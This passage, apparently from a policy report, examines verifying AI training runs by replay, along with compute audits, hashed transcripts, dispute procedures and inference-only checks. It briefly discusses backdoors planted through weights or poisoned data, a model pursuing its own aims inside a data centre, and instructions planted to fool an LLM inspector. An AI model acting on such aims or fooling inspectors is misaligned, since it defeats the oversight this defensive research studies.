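The external auditor examines the company's controls, not its account of how it trained the model. An auditor could replay a segment of training to test whether the company's records are reliable, but none of the four layers calls for this.

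The Accord also creates no legal duties. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. The article is by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. CFIUS agreements must by law be verifiable and enforceable.

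Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed more access for outside evaluators. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he wanted them to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, including to training processes. They could then see checkpoints and logs as the company creates them, which would make it much harder to invent a training history afterwards.

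### Audited reports of how companies use their computing

The most detailed domestic proposal of 2026 would check a company's whole use of computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to slow the development of more capable models by moving computing to other work, and to publish audited figures that prove it. They call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. The process has four steps:

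1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. A research job's entry includes its code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for customer use includes the model, the number of tokens and the text, unless the customer has a contract that forbids keeping it.
2. **Classify.** The company converts different chips to a common unit, and AI systems and staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle.
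3. **Publish.** A report could appear every two weeks, with the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented reports:

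| Use of computing | Without slowing | With slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that an auditor must confirm both that the computing it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other computing. Replay could help with the first. The log already contains a research job's code and data, so an auditor with the seeds and checkpoints could repeat part of the job and check whether it gives the recorded result. Finding other computing takes chip counts and sensors. An auditor would also have to consider whether the company was using another company's AI models to do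 its research, which would leave little trace on its own chips.

Reviewing the 30 sampled projects takes little work and tests whether the company classified its computing correctly. If a tenth of the computing outside capabilities research was really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though a reviewer would still have to recognise it from the company's description. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) says that no definition will exactly match what improves a model, and it favours counting some harmless work as capabilities research over missing real capabilities research. Replay doesn't help with this judgement, because a job can run exactly as recorded and still be mislabelled.

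Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but no company is known to have been through such an audit.

If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reports 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, so the audit could confirm a large shift, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit on individual runs. In a company with 100,000 H100 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which at half their rated speed could do about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than twice the EU's threshold.

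Dean and Larsen also rely on legal advantages that a treaty lacks. They would initially put the reports in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or a channel set by regulation, where false statements carry more serious liability. Companies would state explicitly that they were not using outside computing or mislabelling capabilities research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already says it will act on inaccurate AI disclosures, according to Bracewell's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026), although it is concerned with what investors learn about spending and profits.

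Larsen and Dean estimate in a blog post on their proposal (2026) that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI research by AI systems causes very rapid progress. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. Holland & Knight warn that a court might treat a cap agreed among companies as an agreement to restrict output, which could break competition law. Companies that publish separate reports without agreeing on a cap would probably face less legal risk.

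Some rules would need less detailed checks. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models. An auditor would then check for any training, and would have no declared run to replay.

### Publishing hashed transcripts voluntarily

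Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts before any law requires it. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, and it fixes the company's account of the run on that date, so the company can't later rewrite the account to suit a new law. If a regulator or court asks how the company trained the model, the company can open the relevant part of the record, and an expert can replay it.

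A published hash of training records is useful only if the company keeps the data, checkpoints and software needed to repeat the training. A company that expects trouble could delete them. Lawmakers could require companies to preserve any record whose hash they have published, though that might discourage companies from publishing hashes.

A transcript could also settle disputes over ownership, which was the original purpose of proof-of-learning. Suppose one company accuses another of copying its model and training the copy a little further. The accused company could disclose a transcript that starts from random weights, and a court-appointed expert could replay some segments. A company that had copied the model would have to forge the earlier training history and lie to a court that could question its engineers and demand its cloud bills.

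Replay could expose some backdoors. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, changing the weights directly, or tampering with how the machines combine their gradients. A direct change to the weights would cause a mismatch if the verifier replays the affected segment. Tampering with the gradients would usually do the same if the verifier repeats the work with clean software. Poisoned data in the declared batches would pass, because replay would reproduce the poisoning. Someone would have to search the data as well.

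A company that suspects an employee of tampering with a training run may want to replay it as much as the regulator does. The company can do this on its own machines, without showing its weights to anyone. A government that buys a model for sensitive work could ask for the same check in the contract.

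## Objections to the feasibility of replay in an international agreement

A regulator that doubts a company's records can question its engineers, seize documents and go to court, but two rival states have no court that both will obey. They would have to settle doubtful results between themselves, while each worried about what the other was learning from the inspections. Critics think these difficulties may be too great for replay to work, and some supporters of verification would ban training first and leave replay until later.

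### Keeping a whole software stack repeatable

Exact replay works only if every program involved in training behaves the same way twice. In an online discussion of a draft of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one commenter said these programs include the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the software that combines results between chips, the compiler, each company's own kernels and the programs that prepare the data. Some operations have no repeatable version, chipmakers keep much of the code closed, and any update can break repeatability without anyone noticing. A developer would have to freeze all of this software or keep testing it for as long as the treaty lasted.

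Small risks to repeatability add up across a developer's software. If it has 50 components and each stays repeatable after 99% of its updates, the chance that all 50 are still repeatable after one round of updates is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The commenter also saw a political problem, since the extra work burdens permitted and forbidden computing alike and so gives everyone a reason to keep serious work off the monitored chips.

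The draft's author replied that widely used programs for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek's do so no matter how many requests the chips process together. In the author's tests, the only true randomness came from threads racing to update the same number. The commenter then accepted this for finished models but not for training, where each step depends on the last and, in the commenter's view, there is no way to check a sample with little computation.

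That last claim goes too far, because a replay that starts from a saved checkpoint doesn't have to repeat the steps before it. The lack of independent evidence from large training runs is a more serious problem. The evidence that training can be made repeatable with little overhead comes from DeepSeek's and Thinking Machines' reports about their own production runs and from the eight-chip test described earlier. No outsider is known to have exactly repeated any part of a frontier run.

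The objection also affects some designs more than others. Shavit's original version accepts any result within a tolerance, so a change in rounding matters little, but the three-cluster arrangement and the proposed proofs of training both need exact results. The author also claims repeatability only for fixed conditions, so later replays would need an archive of old software, including closed code, and chips that can still run it. States could not maintain this archive without the chipmakers' help.

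### When a replay fails and nobody knows why

A replayed segment may fail to match because the developer cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or because the verifier's software misjudged an unusual case. *A system overview* calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. It warns that a state has less to fear from detection if it can pass off its violations as malfunctions, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. It cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can follow from ambiguous technical evidence.

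If a verifier checks 10,000 samples a year and one honest sample in 1,000 fails, it will see about ten false alarms. A state that falsifies one record in 1,000 adds about ten more failures, so each failure is as likely to be a fault as a violation. The commenter who raised the software problem also worried that a state could exploit this by staying within the usual rate of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. If a state can pass off half of its detected violations as faults, a 20% chance of detection deters only as much as a 10% chance. By the formula given earlier, the loss from exposure must then exceed nine times the gain instead of four.

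The proposed answer is a graded investigation. The parties would first test the system to learn which false alarms it produces and why. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the one before, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. *A system overview* doesn't spell out the steps, but combining it with the other proposals gives something like this:

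1. The trusted machines replay the segment again. If the result now matches the record, the verifier's equipment was probably at fault.
2. The developer explains the mismatch and opens more of its records, such as intermediate results and reports of faulty chips.
3. Both sides use those records to narrow the mismatch to one step or one operation, much as Verde does.
4. Inspectors examine the chips concerned, and the trusted machines replay the neighbouring segments.
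5. If doubt remains, the inspectorate calls for a temporary pause or a partial penalty, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

A mismatch caused by a hardware fault during the original run is the hardest to resolve, because the fault won't recur in the replay and the developer can't prove its innocence by rerunning the segment. Frequent checkpoints help by limiting the mismatch from a flipped bit to one short segment. Later segments match again because their replay starts from a checkpoint that already contains the error. Forbidden data spread over many segments would cause a mismatch in each, but a developer who confined the data to one short segment could still blame a fault.

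According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the record described earlier, of how many requests the chips process together, makes the check on a finished model's answers pass or fail with exact replay. In training, however, exact replay also exposes every hardware fault. If the 100 to 1,000 silent errors expected in a run of ten million chip-hours fall at random among 1,000 segments, between 10% and 63% of the segments contain at least one. A treaty that used exact replay for training would therefore have to handle faults routinely, and developers would need to find and log them as they happened.

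*A system overview* also envisages AI agents that check sampled records for forbidden uses, and these will sometimes flag innocent work. Rerunning the calculation can't settle such a case, because it shows only whether the calculation was correct. The graded investigation therefore looks workable for questions such as whether an approved model wrote a given answer, but much weaker for judgements about what the answer was for.

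### Whether more assurance means fewer secrets

Each stage of an investigation also reveals more about the developer. Daley, in War on the Rocks, argues that under an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size, this trade-off between verification and secrecy may get worse as verification improves. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what passes between them. They could then work out how fast the other state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

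Political scientists have long argued that arms control is rare partly because access that reassures one state can show it where the other is vulnerable. Daley adds that in AI the difficulties make one another worse. Measures that protect secrets leave uncertainty, which domestic opponents use to demand more access. Better AI analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more from harmless-looking data. Even a series of bare statements that each run complied could show how often a company runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring, these statements might reveal the company's development schedule. A rival could also store them and analyse them again later with better tools.

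Designers of replay systems answer that inspectors need to learn almost nothing. In *If you can't trust then verify*, the auditing computer sends out only a signed message stating that a sampled question and answer complied with the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the recorded hash. An article in Lawfare argues for such methods more generally because they let one party run agreed code on its private data while the other confirms that the right code ran on the right data and sees only the result. Ten thousand yes-or-no results a year come to 1.25 kilobytes, which is too little to leak a model.

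This answers the worry about stolen models well, but it is less complete on what a rival could infer from the pattern of inspections. Daley proposes a standard called filterability, under which the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The network taps described earlier come close to meeting this standard, since an optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. Daley still regards it as conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could meet the standard against a hostile state.

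Limiting results to yes or no also makes failures hard to investigate. A "no" doesn't distinguish cheating from a flipped bit, so inspectors need the details that the design withheld. The more the parties restrict the output, the harder it becomes to attribute a failure, which is a case of the interaction Daley describes. The parties could agree in advance on what each stage of an investigation may reveal, but a state could then provoke failures to learn more, or refuse the later stages on security grounds.

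Cryptography may ease the conflict for finished models sooner than for training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves that a particular model wrote a given reply. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Producing the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing the reply, or 94 times under the heaviest load. The earlier calculation used a factor of 5 × 10⁵. At the higher ratio of 94, an operator that used 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove about one reply in 94,000. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds.

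FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its published protocol, its formally checked version and the running code all match. FlashProve also proves only that the model wrote the reply, so the chips could have done other work too. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who call themselves "cautious optimists" about verification, would be surprised if industry's tools reached the level of secrecy that states demand in arms control. States would probably have to pay for that security themselves.

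### Many small runs instead of one large one

Most replay proposals assume a long training run with data that the developer can fix in advance. Frontier developers increasingly improve a model after that run, through reinforcement learning and many smaller experiments, and AI agents now do some of this work. As described earlier, it is difficult to commit to data that a model generates during training. A separate problem is that small runs can fall below a limit on the size of a single run. A company that spends 10²⁶ operations on a thousand experiments of 10²³ each stays well below a limit of 10²⁵ per run, yet it may learn more from comparing the results than from one large run.

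Replay can be scaled down to smaller jobs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a provider divides a model into blocks of layers and records the values that enter and leave each block. The client picks a block, recomputes it in a trusted execution environment and compares the results. The same procedure covers fine-tuning and single requests to a finished model, with each request treated as one step. However, the system was designed for clients who distrust a commercial provider, and trusted execution is a doubtful basis for verification between states.

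Compute accounting also helps, because it requires an explanation for small jobs as well as large ones. Dean and Larsen propose audited reports that go further, replacing the focus on large runs with the share of all computing that goes to capabilities research. Replay could still confirm that sampled jobs ran as recorded, though not that the company had classified them correctly. This seems a fair reply to the claim that replay is obsolete, but not to the claim that a treaty limiting only the size of training runs would miss much of what matters.

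Replay as a deterrent also relies on cheats fearing exposure, which describes governments and companies but may not describe AI agents. In the discussion of the draft, one commenter asked what happens if the state complies but a model inside the data centre pursues its own aims through permitted channels. The model's traffic would match the recorded hashes and every replay would succeed, because the model really did the computation. Replay would preserve evidence for someone to read, but other safeguards would be needed to deal with the model's behaviour.

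### Banning training first and checking only inference

The AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040* would postpone several of these problems. States would halt training, begin with inference-only verification and introduce verified training later. Inference-only verification is simpler because the verifier can compare the weights and code with an approved list. Without a list, the verifier would have to judge whether an unfamiliar program was training a model, and Rice's theorem rules out a perfect automatic test of this for arbitrary programs.

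The first measure is an interconnect limit like the one Scher and Thiergart proposed, applied to racks of chips. It would remove the fast network that carries gradients between racks. The slower network for questions and answers may still carry about a terabyte a second per rack, enough for training, so inspectors would have to cap it as well. Answering questions takes perhaps a few megabytes a second per rack. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, sending one gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours.

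Low-communication training weakens this limit. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates 146-fold, measured against four bytes per weight, and sent one every 30 steps. At that compression, an update for a trillion weights is 27 gigabytes and takes 46 minutes to send under the cap. If 30 steps take five minutes to compute, training becomes about ten times slower. The true figure is uncertain, because Covenant-72B combined only 20 copies of the model and a frontier data centre would need thousands. But a tenfold slowdown is far short of the thousandfold one that would match the plan's hope that only 0.1% of the world's chips escape monitoring. Slowing the monitored chips much more than that would add little, because the hidden chips would then do most of the forbidden work.

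Memory wipes are meant to stop a rack from building up a new model by itself. The verifier fills the rack's memory with random-looking data that take time to generate, then requests randomly chosen parts and measures how quickly they arrive. A machine that has kept something else in that space can't return them in time. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved model. If inspectors wiped each rack once a day, the rack could bring back at most 864 gigabytes of unapproved data through its capped connection between wipes, or about 26 gigabytes if they wiped it every 43 minutes.

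Wiping racks quickly is difficult. In an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes on its storage drives untouched. Moving the drives out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, but the racks would still be idle during every wipe.

The third measure is to replay a random sample of the model's answers, as described earlier. This detects a rack that is sending out anything other than those answers, except for what can be hidden in rounding differences. But running the replay on the verifier's machines puts users' conversations and the developer's methods at risk.

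Compartmentalisation, proposed by Reuter and colleagues (2026), extends the job-size limit described earlier so that the developer can run the replay on its own machines, but it doesn't work for large training runs. The developer fixes a copy of the model and its code in advance, then divides all of its work into jobs that can each be reproduced from that copy and a small input, using a limited amount of computing. An input of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data and computing, so it can't be a single job. Dividing it into small jobs doesn't help, because each one needs the latest weights and optimiser state, which aren't in the fixed copy. For a model the size of Kimi K3, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, some ten million times the permitted input.

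The idea looks promising because a developer would have to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. One of the proposal's authors acknowledges that various tricks could shrink the training state. The proposal has received little outside scrutiny so far.

Reinforcement learning is the main threat to the whole approach. Much of it consists of running a model to produce answers and scoring them, so it needs much less communication than pre-training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limits on bandwidth alone might hardly slow training for this reason, and that at least one stronger measure would be necessary:

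- proof that approved work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory
- memory wipes every few minutes
- replay so accurate that less than 0.01% of the output could carry hidden data

No known prototype met any of these thresholds when the analysis first appeared. In a later edit, its author judged that states could develop such measures at short notice, most plausibly the first and the third. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had already listed how computing is divided between training and inference among the things that could be verified in 2025 or soon after. That assessment looks optimistic if the state being verified is trying to cheat.

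Chipmakers could build the distinction between training and running models into hardware. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley explain an October 2026 proposal to stop making, for perhaps ten years, chips that can train frontier models, and to make chips that can only run existing models. Chips already in use could still train models, so states would need to monitor them.

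### The case against relying on inference alone

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification, the first stage. Lui doesn't consider it useless or propose going straight to verified training. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause. Verified training is probably harder to achieve, but it would let governments permit some training under agreed limits.

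States that have built only inference checks can enforce a ban on training, but not a limit on its size or a rule about its data. The United States and China may be willing to accept a limit even if neither would accept a ban. Unless work on replaying training continues during a ban, the parties will later have to choose between prolonging the ban and allowing training that nobody can check. But a treaty that waits until training can be verified could come too late to slow AI development. That is a reason to build inference checks first, but a much weaker one if they take money and researchers away from work on verifying training.

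Neither kind of check is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a forum author, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly have owners switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify. Its *Article VII*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, also lets the treaty's agency restrict the connections between chips to separate inference from training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that states can verify rules on AI development, but Amodo develops verification systems and has an interest in that conclusion.

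Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a risk assessment for the US government. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Liron Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI incident to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal instead, and says the technology to confirm China's compliance doesn't exist today. Such a deal would have to rely on whatever inspectors could install within weeks. They could count chips, cut cables and switch machines off, but whether they could replay training would depend on how much of the work had been done beforehand.

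## Research and pilots needed before replay could be deployed

Four research agendas list work needed before rival states could replay each other's training runs. Baker and colleagues based theirs on the literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems in their plan for zero-knowledge proofs of training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists questions for specialists about almost every part of its design. The shorter list in AI Futures Project's *Plan A* reflects the group's preference for checking finished models first.

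| Problem | Baker and colleagues | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | *A system overview* | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | Not on the short list | Faster repeatable attention; descriptions of how each chip rounds | Faster software that imitates a chip's rounding | Not listed |
| Evidence capture | Taps, sensors and ways to analyse their records | An open tap design; a way to match traffic to transcripts | Hardware that cleans and hashes traffic | Equipment for checking inference in existing data centres |
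| Replay site | Small clusters that both sides can guard | None, because proofs replace it | Installation, power and limits on leaks | AI auditors that keep data private |
| Forged records | Tests for deceptive code and data | A proof of backpropagation; the smallest change worth hiding | Attacks by independent testers | Not listed |
| Disputes | Not on the short list | Telling hardware faults from tampering | An agreed series of investigations | Not listed |

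All four want monitoring equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centres. They disagree most about the replay site, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid.

The problems also depend on one another. Nobody can set a tolerance or test a forgery properly without knowing how much honest repetitions of a training run differ, so repeatable training comes first. Replay then needs a place to run and evidence that the developer did not produce alone. Testers can attack the whole system only when these exist, and the rules for disputes depend on how often the system fails.

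### Repeatable training on large clusters

Attention causes most of the slowdown from repeating a training run exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slows the backward half of attention, which calculates its gradients, by 23–82%, with larger slowdowns on longer texts. The whole training step slows much less because the backward half of attention is a small part of it. They want a version with a slowdown of less than 5% on texts of 8,000 tokens or more. The best recent software, DASH, runs 1.28 times as fast as the ordinary repeatable version, which would cut an 82% slowdown to about 42%.

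Chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel add and round numbers in different ways, and engineers must currently describe each chip by hand before a proof can cover it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would like to generate these descriptions automatically and to find out how many test calculations are enough to confirm that a description is correct. Building software that imitates a developer's chips, as *A system overview* proposes, requires the same knowledge.

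The next useful test would be to repeat part of a training run on thousands of chips while an outsider watched, because the published measurements come from only eight chips.

### Evidence that matches the training record

A fixed data format lets an auditor match traffic to a transcript. The format could come from NVIDIA or from a modified version of its software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a third option, a small signed library between that software and the network card. The library would send the tap a copy of the data in a standard layout, so it would not depend on NVIDIA's internal code. The auditor would also need an independent record of which connection carries which data, because the developer's machines assign the connections when training starts.

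Finished models are easier to monitor than training runs. *A system overview* proposes enclosing as few as a few hundred chips behind taps if the chips only answer questions. For training, the enclosure might have to cover the whole cluster, or the taps would have to read the much faster networks inside it. Amodo is testing whether optical splitters work at those speeds. If they do not, installing taps there will take longer and cost more.

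Even for taps at the edge of a data centre, researchers still need to measure what the traffic of a working AI data centre consists of. The low cost estimate for these taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the volume of users' questions and answers.

A tap also needs a device that removes hidden messages from the traffic. Researchers at Rice University built the most advanced one identified in *A system overview* by reprogramming a commercial switch. A treaty would probably need a simpler version built on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for one fixed task. Nobody has built this version, though *A system overview* describes it as the engineering task most ready to start.

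### A place to run the replay

States could put a replay site in every monitored data centre or share a few sites. A site in each data centre would keep secrets inside the building, but every extra site is another place they might leak. Shared sites would require the developer to send its data out securely. *A system overview* leaves this choice open, along with how to install and power each side's machines, how to feed them data and code, and how much leakage through deliberate faults the parties could accept.

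*A system overview* suggests that a site might be as small as three server racks. That may be enough for checking the answers users receive, but not for checking training at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. A rack of 72 chips as fast as the H100, running at half speed, would need about 29 hours to repeat ten of Llama's training steps. Each of the three clusters would have to do the same work.

Shielding is another obstacle. Existing filters that stop information leaking through power lines meet strict military standards, but workers assemble and test them mostly by hand. Data centres would need cheaper ones in large numbers. *A system overview* argues that the replay site, unlike the developer's own servers, cannot tolerate even a small leak, because the verifier controls some of the machines there.

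The TrustGuard prototype supports the idea of using a small device to control what leaves a processor. Its "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's calculations and releases a result only if the results match. The sentry's design takes 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to check formally. But TrustGuard assumes one trusted sentry, whereas a treaty would need several that check one another.

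### Tests that a forger cannot pass

Baker and colleagues ask for tests that detect code and data designed to fool replay, and for better workload modelling to limit the spare computing available to a forger. They also want red teams (groups hired to attack a system) to try to defeat the proposals. Companies or intelligence agencies could do this, or the US standards agency NIST could run a public contest.

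Besides the finished protocol, a useful red team would need a true transcript and a large computing budget, because a dishonest developer would start with both. *A system overview* points out that a state could build a copy of the verification system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably, so public testers would have to be at least as inventive as a national intelligence service.

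Automated inspectors also need testing before deployment. *A system overview* describes a system by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model reads measurements such as a chip's power use, memory use and temperature, and judges whether the chip is training or answering questions. A developer could plant instructions for the inspecting model in the data it reads.

Designers also need to know how much cheating matters. *A system overview* asks what scale of hidden computing would defeat an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow a period of very rapid, AI-driven progress by a factor of about six (80% confidence range 3.5 to 8). Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software is improving today. Until that is clearer, a government can't say whether a 5% margin of error is tolerable.

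### Evidence for settling disputes

The parties need to know how often honest replays fail before they can agree on what a failed replay means. By the sampling arithmetic used earlier, 3,000 honest replays without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fail. This test is easy to run on a model's answers to users, which take seconds each to check. For training, the 1,000-chip cluster assumed earlier would need about seven years to replay 3,000 segments of 100 steps from a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or about nine months if the segments were ten steps long. Testers would probably use smaller models and then have to judge whether replays of larger runs would fail at the same rate.

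Small pilots will also miss hardware faults, because at the error rates given earlier, a rack of 32 chips would have one silent error every 13 to 130 days. Testers would have to introduce faults deliberately. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want statistical tests that tell natural faults from tampering. Natural faults should be random or linked to known causes such as heat and failing memory, while tampering may leave a different pattern. Researchers would first have to measure how errors occur on current chips.

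Software bugs can also produce false accusations. Developers write training code in ordinary programming languages, and someone has to convert it into the fixed description that the proposed proofs use. A bug in the conversion software would make an honest developer's proof fail, though it wouldn't let a dishonest developer's proof pass.

*A system overview* treats the content of an investigation as partly political and asks for help from people with experience verifying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements.

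### What engineers have built

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the most relevant pilot, a system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips that combines network taps with recomputation. The recomputation uses DiFR, which reruns a model's answers and judges statistically whether the declared model produced them, allowing for rounding. The pilot therefore checks inference rather than training. Amodo reports no results from it and names no funder.

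Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed in which a red team attacks verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government pays for the red team, which has authority over the test plan and publishes negative findings as well as successes. The red team's control of the tests should make the results more credible than a company's own demonstration. Amodo's account does not include any results from the testbed or name the government.

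Amodo has also run the memory-wipe test described earlier. *A system overview* estimates that wiping a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its drives would take hours.

Only small research experiments, such as Liu and Sharma's on two GPUs, have tested training replay. No public pilot is known to have combined a training transcript, independent traffic records, machines that both sides accept and an opponent trying to cheat.

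Commercial demand partly explains this. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which model is running as practical with current methods and useful to companies. A developer could use such a proof to detect tampering by its own staff. Participants named evidence about training, such as how much computing a run used, as a direction for future research.

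Fine-tuning would be an easier place to start. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* calls training small add-ons the natural starting point for proofs because the main model stays fixed, and the same reasoning applies to replay. A checkpoint for an add-on with 100 million weights would take about a gigabyte, compared with four terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with mathematics and coding tasks that a simple program can score, so that the verifier would not also have to check the training of a scoring model.

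### How long the work might take

| Technology | Published estimate | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and replay machines added to existing data centres | Weeks or months to deploy | A requirement that *A system overview* sets, using parts already on sale |
| AI systems that analyse secret data and release only a harmless result | One to four years | A judgement by Scher and Thiergart; the models must be trustworthy and hard to trick |
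| Zero-knowledge proof of concept for training | About 36 months | Coordinated work on thirteen problems in parallel |
| Custom verification chips | Six to ten years | Design, formal checks, manufacture, certification and installation across clusters |

The estimate for the AI Futures Project's verification plan falls between these figures. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the project's scenario, says the technology would take one to two years to prepare. The plan starts with inference, so this is not an estimate for replaying training.

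The 36 months would end in mid-2029 if work had begun when Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026. A delay in solving any of three problems would delay the whole project: repeatable attention, matching network traffic to the transcript, and a proof of backpropagation. The first two are engineering tasks with measurable targets, and the third is the riskiest. No published estimate covers replaying a frontier training run on machines that two rivals both trust.

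### Funding and government action

Some of the field's money has come from philanthropy. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists quick research grants from the workshop's organisers, and an incubator run by the funder Coefficient Giving for people who want to found or join organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a US policy group, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal on AI verification and evaluation, plus help finding funding and a team. The Astral Codex Ten post's author has recommended grants to groups building the technology, and the AI Futures Project is considering prizes for further research.

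Baker and colleagues would also like funding from government AI safety institutes and DARPA, the US defence research agency. They suggest that companies volunteer for pilots or run them with the safety institutes. *A system overview* argues that the field lacks people and a shared plan, and that a clear design would make it easier to hire and raise money.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress advised the US government to speed up verification technology, one of seven areas in its recommendations. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the recommendations, are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they recommend only steps that would have few downsides, or be useful anyway, if the feared risks do not appear. Research on replay meets that criterion fairly well, since funding it does not commit a government to a treaty.

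Congress has concentrated on disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend incident reporting to models that companies use only internally. Neither bill would give officials a way to check a training record.

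Also in July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. At least one government has paid for related work, as the red team at Lucid Computing's testbed shows. No government is known to have funded a pilot that replays training, or to have tried one with a rival.

Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, as a template for cooperation. Two governments could try something similar with replay by re-running part of the training of an open model such as Pythia, whose data and data order are public. Each side could then test the equipment and the dispute procedure without handing over a secret model.
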